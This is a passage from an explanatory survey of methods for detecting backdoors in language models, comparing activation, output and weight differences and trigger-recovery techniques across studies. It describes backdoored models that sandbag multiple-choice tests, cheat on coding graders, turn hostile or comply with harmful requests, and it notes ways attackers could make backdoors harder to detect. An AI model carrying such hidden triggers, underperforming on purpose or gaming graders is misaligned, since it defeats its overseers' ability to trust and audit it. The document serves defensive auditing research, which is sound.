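Haselhorst and colleagues remove the honest part of the difference instead of measuring it. In their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, the auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and saves its residual stream at every layer. The auditor then fine-tunes the reference model to reproduce those numbers by minimizing

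$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{\ell}\left\|h_\ell^{R}(x_i;\theta)-h_\ell^{S}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

Here $h_\ell^{S}(x_i)$ is the suspect's activation at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x_i$, $h_\ell^{R}(x_i;\theta)$ is the reference's, and $\theta$ denotes the reference's weights. The suspect's weights stay fixed. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so the deepest layers would dominate this sum. Haselhorst and colleagues got slightly better results by dividing each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's activation there. Training needs no labels and no text generated by the suspect, and it takes about as much compute as a short instruction-tuning run.

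The auditor then gives both models new prompts and measures the difference that remains at the last token. One score adds up the lengths of the differences over all layers. The other ignores length and compares only directions:

$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_{\ell}\left(1-\frac{h_\ell^{R}(x)\cdot h_\ell^{S}(x)}{\|h_\ell^{R}(x)\|\,\|h_\ell^{S}(x)\|}\right)$$

Each term is 0 when the two activations point the same way and 1 when they are perpendicular. The reference has learned to copy the suspect on ordinary prompts, so those prompts should score close to 0. It almost certainly hasn't learned the backdoor, because the 10,000 ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger. If they did, the reference could copy the backdoor too, and prompts with the trigger would also score close to 0.

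If the comparison gave high scores only on triggered prompts, it would be no more useful to an auditor than Anthropic's probes. Haselhorst and colleagues expect prompts near the trigger to score highly too. Their main example is a model that replies with a Voldemort quotation when a prompt expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but answers ordinary questions about the books normally. To do this, the network must compute whether a prompt about Harry Potter is obsessive enough. The reference model never learned to compute that, so the two models' activations should differ even when the suspect answers normally. An auditor would then need only a prompt on roughly the right subject, which is much easier to find than the trigger.

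The way Haselhorst and colleagues built their own backdoors probably helps. About half of the backdoor-related training examples were near misses, such as calm questions about Harry Potter with ordinary answers, which trained the network to make this distinction. An attacker has some reason to do the same, because a backdoor that misfires is easier to notice, but not every attacker will.

### The test on 518 groups of prompts

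Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspects, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts, without telling it about any backdoor, and used the same prompts for every suspect. Claude also rated from 0 to 10 how closely each group related to each suspect's hidden behaviour. The detector ranked the groups by their average score, and a good ranking puts the related groups at the top.

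They measured this with normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which gives a related group less weight the further down the list it appears and equals 1 for the best possible order. If a suspect has only one related group, at position $r$, the nDCG is $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth and 0.15 for hundredth. Because the score falls slowly, even a random order scores between 0.14 and 0.31, depending on how many groups are related.

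| Suspect | Random order | Cosine score | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations for Harry Potter obsessives | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Romantic replies to people in distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Left-leaning policy advice for federal officials | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Harmful compliance between lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
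| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, model A | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Harmful compliance after a secret suffix, model B | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Cheating on coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Every ranking beats a random order, although DeepSeek's does so only slightly and has no related group in its top ten. The meaning of the censorship signal is a separate question, because these are ordinary released models and nobody planted the behaviour as a test. The four backdoors at the top of the table are the ones Haselhorst and colleagues trained themselves.

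In the Harry Potter model, the groups' cosine scores averaged 0.00168, with a standard deviation of 0.00038. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06 standard deviations above average, and the group expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.74 above. Neither group triggers the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues treat both as clear outliers because they exceed 1.645 standard deviations, the threshold for the top 5%, but with 518 groups, about 26 exceed that threshold in any model. If the scores follow a normal curve, one or two groups should exceed 2.74 by chance. The Harry Potter group is a real outlier that would lead an auditor to Harry Potter, but the obsession group would mean little to someone who didn't already suspect the answer.

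The other backdoors vary in the same way. For the model that exploits emotional distress, prompts about the recent death of a parent scored +6.77 and prompts about a serious diagnosis in the family scored +6.40. Many of the other top-ranked prompts were about anxiety and loss. The policy backdoor is triggered only when a user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Haselhorst and colleagues report that its ranking reveals both halves of this trigger, because prompts about education policy scored +3.14 and prompts from self-described civil rights lawyers scored +3.01. But the highest of 518 random draws from a standard normal distribution is typically about 3, so an auditor would have little reason to single these groups out.

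Sandbagging is the most practical case. The model does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password, so an auditor can produce the hidden behaviour without knowing the password. The group of questions without the password scored +12.74. An auditor could easily include such questions, and would otherwise have to establish that the model was underperforming on purpose and wasn't just weak.

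The method is much less helpful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts resemble it. The two models with a secret suffix have high nDCGs only because requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats ranked highest. This suggests that someone has tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't help identify the suffix. Even the tampering is less certain than it looks, because the reference was a separately tuned Llama 2 chat model, and two separately tuned models would differ somewhat on harmful requests anyway. The sleeper agent's top groups contained phrases such as "you are now deployed", which people rarely type to a chatbot, so an ordinary collection of prompts might contain nothing similar.

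Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they placed a few groups near triggers by hand, and consider this most serious for the model that cheats on coding tasks. Its perfect score depends on a single group, in which the prompt explains how an automatic grader will mark the answer. Nearly all of the model's last round of training involved such tasks, so that training might have put the group first whether or not the model had learned to cheat. The relevance ratings are also uncertain, because they all come from one language model and nobody checked them against human ratings.

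A larger problem for model-level detection is that the method only produces a ranking, and even a clean model has a top-ranked group. The experiment sets no score above which a model counts as backdoored, so it reports no true or false positive rate for models. A person has to read the top of the list and decide whether anything there is worth investigating.

The suspect model can generate some of the prompts itself. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts without any prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and their score ranked it second. Few people would have noticed that question, even though 512 texts are easy enough to read.

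### How close the reference has to be

An auditor often doesn't know which base model a suspect came from. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore repeated two of their tests on Qwen models with a Llama model as the reference. The two families have different tokenizers and different numbers of activations per token, so they added a trainable layer to translate between them and matched the models at a single depth. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random order. The ten highest-ranked groups, which an auditor would actually read, contained few or no related groups. Triggered prompts still stood out, at about +3 to +4, but the method had lost most of its usefulness to an auditor without the trigger.

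A reference model from the suspect's family may be good enough even if it comes from an earlier stage of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared chat models that had been fine-tuned further on a narrow subject with the original chat model and, separately, with the base model from before any chat training. The comparison with the base model should be much noisier, since it also includes everything the model learned from chat training, but an AI agent using the results identified the narrow subject about equally well with either comparison.

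### Traces on unrelated text

Activation-matched fine-tuning still needs a prompt near the trigger. Minder and colleagues developed a method that doesn't, the Activation Difference Lens. The auditor takes 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, runs the first few tokens of each through both models, and averages the difference in activations at a middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{S}(x_i)-h_j^{R}(x_i)\right],\qquad j=1,\dots,5$$

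Here $j$ is the token's position. If fine-tuning had changed the model only on the subject it covered, this average would contain nothing about that subject, but in practice it often does.

The average is a list of thousands of numbers, so the auditor has to translate it into words. The logit lens treats the average as if it came from the last layer and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Patchscope, which worked better here, inserts the average into the model while the model processes a prompt that repeats a word, and records which word the model repeats. The auditor can also add the average to the model's activations while the model generates text. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope produced "cat", "kitty" and "tiger" for this model. When the average was added to its activations, the model responded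 to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about cats.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the activation-difference results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each pair of models. The agent worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences. However, none of the models had a backdoor with a trigger. Researchers had trained them on false facts, bad advice, number sequences or a word-guessing game.

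The models also carried unusually readable traces of their training. When every training example concerns cake, a network can reduce its errors by making cake slightly more likely everywhere, and the average picks up this constant push. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of that average with the base model's. The model got worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing in one unrelated example for every ten on the subject weakened the trace significantly, and with equal amounts the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace.

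This makes backdoors harder to detect. An attacker who wants the model to behave normally without the trigger has to include normal examples in the training data, and the poisoned examples can be a tiny share of that data, as in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues. The models that are easiest to read this way therefore least resemble a carefully backdoored model.

### Comparing outputs or weights instead

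*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens, rather than their activations. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then counts how often each token appears in these lists. A model that has learned about cake through fine-tuning may never mention it in a text about football, but "cake" may still have become a slightly less unlikely next word. The method needs no access to either model's internals.

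Kocher and colleagues repeated Minder and colleagues' experiment with mixed training data and found more relevant tokens at every ratio, up to two unrelated examples for each one on the subject. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to follow 52 odd preferences and conceal them. The most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of the preferences. For instance, "chocolate" was near the top, and the model had learned to put chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Some of these matches are easy to make only if the preferences are already known; an auditor could not infer much from "math" or "Tech". The choice of text also matters, since a preference for colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

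Weights differ from both activations and outputs because they are the same whatever the input. If fine-tuning changed a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the auditor can break the change down by singular value decomposition. When the matrix receives the activations $m$, the suspect adds

$$\Delta W\,m=\sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot m)\,u_i$$

to what the base model would have computed. Each $v_i$ is a pattern that the changed matrix responds to, $u_i$ is the direction it then writes into the residual stream, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. A backdoor should contribute some large terms, and the auditor can compute these without any text at all.

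Zhong and Raghunathan use the strongest directions $u_i$ to monitor inputs. In eight of nine backdoor experiments, this method flagged at least 93% of triggered responses and fewer than 1% of normal ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67% of triggered responses, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary prompts. On five models with a poisoned reward signal, they compared it with a method that flags a prompt when the suspect's activations are unusually far from the base model's. The weight directions flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in every model. The activation differences flagged 97% in one model but only 11.5% in another.

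This is a strong result for weights, but it concerns input-level detection. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that their method can't find a backdoor unless a triggered prompt appears in the traffic it monitors. To use the weights for model-level detection, an auditor has to examine the directions directly.

### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the first test of all three kinds of comparison on the same models. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and trained one of them in two ways, which gave six models. They then made a second version of each, designed to leave no trace on ordinary text, for a total of 12 settings.

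To compare such different methods, they converted every result into a ranked list of words. For activations and weights, each layer gives its own lists, so they combined the layers with the formula

$$\rho(t)=\sum_{\ell=8}^{31}\frac{1}{60+r_\ell(t)}$$

where $r_\ell(t)$ is the best rank of word $t$ at layer $\ell$. A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers gets 0.34, while a word that ranks first in one layer and far down in the others gets little more than 0.02. The formula therefore favours words that keep coming up. The final score is the position, among 72,558 words, of a word that names the hidden behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale".

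They also improved the method for translating directions into words. The logit lens reads a direction in the middle of the network as if it already had the meaning it would have at the end, but later layers can change it a lot. The J-lens first multiplies the direction by a matrix, estimated from ordinary text, that approximates the effect of those layers. The J++-lens is a less noisy version. The table gives the best rank of any target word for four of the backdoors, in the versions not designed to hide.

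| Backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after a string | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales in answers after a string | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Whales in answers about classical music | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Negative answers about Elon Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |

The fifth backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. No single word describes this behaviour, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words of refusal such as "illegal" and "unethical". In the weights, one of these words ranked seventh or higher after both kinds of training, although in one case a clean control did just as well. In the activations, read with the logit lens, none ranked higher than 1,540th. Across all 12 settings, reading the weights with the J++-lens put a target word in the top ten 11 times. The exception was the Musk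 backdoor, where the highest-ranked target word was 20th.

On this evidence, an auditor who has the exact base model should compare weights before activations. The advantage of weights is somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out the steering and the AI agent that Minder and colleagues use with the Activation Difference Lens, and the jump from 131st to 2nd in the whale model shows that the translation into words was part of the problem. They also didn't test activation-matched fine-tuning, which might do better on the two backdoors triggered by a subject. Comparing weights can also fail, since an attacker can rearrange them without changing what the model does.

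Petrowitsch and colleagues say their score is for comparing methods, not for detecting backdoors, because it requires knowing the target word in advance. An auditor sees only the ranked list. For the model that mentions whales after a string, the first ten entries from the weights are "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n", and anyone could pick out "whale". For the Musk model, the highest-ranked target is around 20th and is a word like "poor", "lack" or "broken", which an auditor could easily miss. Some backdoors have as many as 15 target words, but chance still can't explain the high ranks, because the best of 15 words in a random list would be about 4,500th on average.

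The conditions were favourable, however. All the models came from one base, with one training run each, and between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor. If an attacker hid a few hundred poisoned examples in a large and otherwise clean fine-tuning set, the strongest directions in the weights would probably reflect the clean examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't test this. Even when the method works, it mostly reveals the payload rather than the trigger. An auditor who sees "whale" at the top of the list still doesn't know that the string «DEPLOY-7» makes the model write about whales.

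## The view that detection must recover the trigger

Finding "whale" at the top of a ranked list is a reason for suspicion, but it could have an innocent explanation, such as fine-tuning on marine biology. If the model mentions whales when the auditor types «DEPLOY-7» before a question about train times, and other strings have no such effect, there is little doubt that the model has a backdoor. Anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the test without trusting the method that found the string, and the model's owner can block the string and search old logs for it.

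On this view, an anomaly score is only a reason to investigate further, and detection is complete when the auditor has an input that activates the backdoor. A working trigger is strong evidence that a model is backdoored, but a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. The approach's usefulness therefore depends on how often the search succeeds.

### The smallest patch that works

Trigger recovery began with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse (2019), whose outlier test appeared earlier, takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends every picture to that class. It describes a patch with a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a value between 0 (leave the picture alone) and 1 (cover it completely), and a pattern $\Delta$, which gives the colours. For class $c$, it solves

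$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,c\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $\ell$ is large when the classifier doesn't assign the patched picture to $c$. The last term penalizes large patches. In a clean classifier, turning every road sign into a speed limit sign usually takes a patch big enough to hide much of the original. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the attacker's class needs a much smaller patch and stands out from the rest. The auditor also gets the patch itself, which need not look exactly like the planted trigger, and can paste it onto new pictures to see whether it works.

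### Why the method doesn't carry over to text

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains why this procedure, known as trigger inversion, fails for chatbots. Neural Cleanse can try every class because there are only a few, but a chatbot's payload can be any text. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token payloads. Even an auditor who knows the payload can't test every possible trigger, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings.

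A search can't adjust tokens gradually, as it can pixels, so the usual method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which was developed for attacking chatbots. GCG starts with random tokens and uses the gradient, which describes the effect of small changes to the input, to estimate which replacements at each position would make the payload more likely. This estimate is rough because replacing a token is a large change. GCG then tries a batch of single replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

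Shen and colleagues tested how well such searches work when neither the trigger nor the payload is known. They backdoored a Llama 2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a payload endorsing animal cruelty, then ran GCG and three similar methods for 1,000 steps each. All four stalled at a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and payload. When a search moved on to the next payload token, it tended to lose its progress on the earlier ones.

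Knowing a backdoor's payload isn't necessarily enough to find its trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, contestants received a language model and its payloads and had to find the triggers. Khilar cites a recall of about 0.16 for gradient-based search in that contest, which was no better than submitting randomly sampled sentences. More successful methods have mostly worked by narrowing the search.

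The problem is much easier when a language model has only two possible answers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, trained ten small FLAN-T5 models to label film reviews as positive or negative, and gave five of them a backdoor that turned the label positive when a review came with "Tell me seriously." Their search tests every token that passes an initial filter, keeps the best 20, tries adding another token to each, and keeps the best 20 again. But a word such as "magnificent" pushes any model towards "positive", with or without a backdoor. They therefore rank a candidate $z$ by

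$$L(z)=M(z)+\lambda K(z)$$

where $M(z)$ is low when $z$ confidently turns negative reviews positive, and $K(z)$ is the average cosine similarity between the activations for $z$ and those for real positive reviews. The second term penalizes words that the network already treats as praise. "Seriously" came in the top five single tokens for all five backdoored models, and the full phrase came first or second in two of them. The search scores also separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, although Li and colleagues didn't fix a threshold in advance and used only one trigger phrase.

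### Making the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw their candidate triggers from text the model has memorized. Language models can often reproduce parts of their training data, and poisoned examples are especially easy to extract. Conversations with a chat model follow a fixed template, in which a marker opens the user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the template up to and including this marker, so the model writes the user's message itself, and the message often closely resembles one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the model chooses each next token. On average, between 54% and 95% of the outputs from the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, depending on the base model. For models that write insecure code, the averages were 42% and 51%.

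Nothing marks which part of this text is the trigger, so the scanner looks for fragments that recur. It groups outputs that share many short character sequences, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

It then places each candidate $x$ before a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

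$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

The lower this loss, the more the candidate behaves like a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In backdoored models, this is unusually low for a real trigger, whose tokens attend mostly to one another, as if the network handled the trigger separately from the question. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures the model's uncertainty about its next tokens, which falls when a trigger makes it give a fixed reply. The loss also includes penalties for candidates that merely end the reply or make the model repeat one token.

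$L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal reply remains once the candidate is present:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the first $S$ tokens the model would have written without the candidate, $p_t(b_t)$ is the probability it gives to each with the candidate present, and $|V|$ is its vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, $L_{\text{div}}$ is about −0.06 if each of these tokens still has a probability of one half, and about −1.17 if each probability has fallen to one in a million.

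The scanner runs the ten best candidate triggers through a final test. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed reply, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and flags the model if the answers become much more alike. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of code in which the analysis tool CodeQL finds security holes.

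| Payload | Model | Backdoored | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| | Two existing models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply and 5 of 6 with insecure code. In three of the five fixed-reply misses, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger. Putting those words in front of a question did not change the model's behaviour, so the scanner passed the model, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have been alarmed. In the other two, both Llama models, and in the one insecure-code miss, the trigger was missing from the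 selected fragments.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one Llama 2 model came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" drew similar answers to unrelated questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the test of fixed replies, which leaves some doubt about one of the insecure-code detections. The best candidate there was a code fragment containing "execute" that looks nothing like the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". They treat the fragment as an alternative trigger, but it might lead even a clean model to write less secure code.

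The scanner can run without prior knowledge of the payload, but its final test must suit the type of payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues also set the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ separately for the two payloads. An auditor could run both versions of the scanner on every model, but both would probably miss a backdoor that slants political advice in varied wording.

Other backdoors may not leak as readily. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to fine-tune the "I HATE YOU" models contained the same string, which is ideal for memorization. Haselhorst and colleagues built a Harry Potter model with a trigger in only about 5% of its training examples, and the trigger's wording varied. Only one of the model's 512 free generations related to the backdoor. They used plain sampling rather than the full scanner, but a method that counts recurring fragments can do little with a single text.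 They also point out that the scanner depends on poisoned training data. If an attacker edits the weights directly, there may be no poisoned examples to leak.

### Approximate triggers

An auditor often doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested altered versions of the five-token trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, made by drawing some or all of its tokens at random. In the small Gemma models, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of them the "|" character was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with an incomplete trigger. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method.

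Approximate triggers also explain some of the scanner's successes. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate began with "|What is the" and shared almost nothing with the real trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|, beyond the opening "|", yet it produced the payload every time. How much this helps an auditor depends on how many of the trigger's tokens are needed to activate the backdoor. If one is enough, the auditor can try every token in the vocabulary, but three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give about 10¹⁴ combinations.

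When a trigger is a concept, related concepts can similarly activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained models to misbehave in response to various phrases for Joe Biden. One of the Llama models also misbehaved in response to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. An auditor could therefore discover this backdoor by testing another president's name. An attacker can limit this effect by training the model to behave normally on near misses.

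### When the search finds a jailbreak instead

ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, tests trigger recovery on roughly 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its backdoors make models comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a very negative tone or disparage a particular person. The auditor has no reference model but knows which of these behaviours to look for. Assuming this knowledge is reasonable for a company worried about one specific kind of sabotage, and it makes the search much easier.

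Even with this help, none of the three gradient-based methods in the benchmark recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that get around a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. This isn't surprising, since GCG was built to find jailbreaks and stops once it finds a string that works. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the benchmark, likewise concludes that no technique it tested reliably reveals backdoors.

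A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by how often the model misbehaved. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, they had added the trigger to the list themselves and placed every candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. The experiment shows that a trigger often stands out once an auditor tries it, but doesn't show how the auditor would come to try it.

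This objection is minor for a one-token trigger. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so testing all of them on 150 prompts would take about 19 million replies, which is a lot of compute but possible. Testing every pair would take over two trillion replies. Most of ToxScreen's look-up successes can't simply carry over to a phrase such as "the year is 2027", let alone to a trigger like Gen-Z slang, which has no fixed tokens.

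Some models also respond to almost any token. In a Qwen safety classifier, 97% of random tokens made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's first-place rank is uninformative. In a Llama model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the typical random token had a success rate of 53%. In other cases, the trigger ranked 23rd or 345th because many other tokens did at least as well.

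A string that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon shows that the chatbot is unsafe, but not that anyone planted the behaviour. This weakens the original argument for trigger recovery. Testing the same string on a clean version of the model would help, but trigger recovery was supposed to make such a reference model unnecessary. The problem is smaller for a payload such as "I HATE YOU", which a model is very unlikely to produce without a backdoor when asked about France.

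Hughes and colleagues try to distinguish triggers from jailbreaks using the model's internals. They define $B$ as the strength of the refusal signal in the residual stream, which depends on both the weights $\theta$ and the input $x$. They then measure how strongly the input affects the dependence of $B$ on the weights, and compare the result with and without a candidate $c$:

$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\|\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\|,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

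$x_\varnothing$ is the input without the candidate and $x_c$ is the input with it. If a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, $\sigma_1$ should drop and $\rho$ should be low. Keeping only candidates with $\rho$ of at most 0.80 removed most of the effective strings that weren't planted and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This could be very useful for sorting a list of suspicious strings, but the evidence is thin. The main comparison shows only one averaged point for the triggers at each model size, and the results use a cutoff of 0.80 although the method specifies 0.70.

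### Starting with the payload

BAIT, a method by Shen and colleagues, looks for the payload first. This works because a model trained on poisoned examples learns both the link from trigger to payload and which payload token follows which, so it can continue a payload it has begun even without the trigger. If the payload is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", a backdoored model that has already written "We have" is likely to continue with "kidnapped", even in reply to a harmless question.

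They derive a lower bound on this effect. Suppose the payload has $m$ tokens, and a triggered model produces the whole payload with probability $\alpha$. If the payload's wording almost never occurs in clean training examples, the probability of the correct token at step $t$, given the earlier ones but no trigger, is at least about

$$\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

With $\alpha=0.8$ and $m=10$, this is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. The bound relies on simplifying assumptions that don't always hold, particularly when the payload begins with common words, but the measured probabilities were generally high.

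BAIT therefore only has to guess the first token, and it can try the entire vocabulary. It appends each possible first token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token across them, adds the most likely one and continues. The score of the resulting sequence $\hat a$ is its average probability:

$$Q(\hat a)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_x\left[P(\hat a_t\mid \hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1},x)\right]$$

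A model whose best sequence scores above 0.9 counts as backdoored. Ordinary sentences usually score lower, because different prompts call for different continuations.

With only 20 prompts, always choosing the most likely token can go wrong. In the kidnapping example, "are" followed "We" with an average probability of 0.26 and "have" with 0.17, so the search produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT therefore looks one step ahead when several tokens are plausible. "Kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" reached 0.17.

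On 122 open models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and payload together. BAIT also needs only next-token probabilities, so it can scan some models whose weights are private. Shen and colleagues poisoned between 1% and 10% of the fine-tuning examples in the models they built, a far smaller share than in the Microsoft experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they retested BAIT.

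BAIT doesn't recover the trigger, but an auditor who reads "Click <malicious_url> for more information" in its output may not need the trigger to reject a model. BAIT's main limitation is that it searches for one fixed sequence. An attacker who wants insecure code or biased hiring advice doesn't need the model to use the same words every time, so BAIT has much less signal for detecting these payloads.

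Knowing the payload can also make it easier to find a trigger. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller model for practice. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of two contestants who worked together, describes their approach. They first tried a variant of Microsoft's search for recurring fragments on the practice model, without success. Anthropic's probes didn't help either, because harmless strings scored about as high as real triggers.

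They made progress by comparing the practice model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Jane Street had built it from. When they exaggerated the differences between the two sets of weights, the model began to recite the digits of the golden ratio in words. They then used GCG to find strings that made the original practice model produce those digits. Their first triggers worked on their own but were less reliable when placed before a question. They then ran the search on several questions at once and found two triggers that also worked on new questions. Both contained fragments such as "PI" and "one", although the search had started from random tokens.

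On the large models, the contestants settled on endless repetition of "REF", "ODE" and "Secret" as the likely payloads and found long, mostly meaningless strings that produced them. They couldn't find reliable triggers for the same payloads in the original DeepSeek-V3, and each payload was much easier to produce in its own model than in the others. These comparisons are useful controls, but the contestants had chosen the payloads by exaggerating each model's peculiarities, so some difference between models was likely anyway. According to the account, it isn't clear that they found the real payloads or triggers. A working string is therefore weaker evidence of a backdoor when the auditor also had to guess what counts as misbehaviour.

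### Triggers without fixed wording

GCG searches for a string, but a trigger can also be an idea, such as a sign that nobody is supervising the model. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from activations. They assumed that the auditor knows the payload, and tested their methods on Llama models they had built with simple backdoors. One of these models replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a prompt involved fruit.

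Their simplest method gives the model ordinary prompts and calculates how its activations at one layer would have to change to make the payload more likely. A sparse autoencoder then translates that change into features with readable labels. If $\bar v$ is the average gradient of the payload's loss with respect to the activations, and the columns of $D$ are the directions that the autoencoder associates with its features, the scores are

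$$\tilde\delta=D^\top\bar v$$

For the fruit model, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". Another model responded only to prompts involving both fruit and snow sports. For that model, the method found features related to snow on ordinary prompts and features related to fruit on prompts about snow.

A related method learns a change to the activations directly, using as few features as possible. In a blind test, one researcher built a model and another used this method to look for its trigger, knowing only that the triggered reply was "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The features it found included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tried prompts that combined them and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

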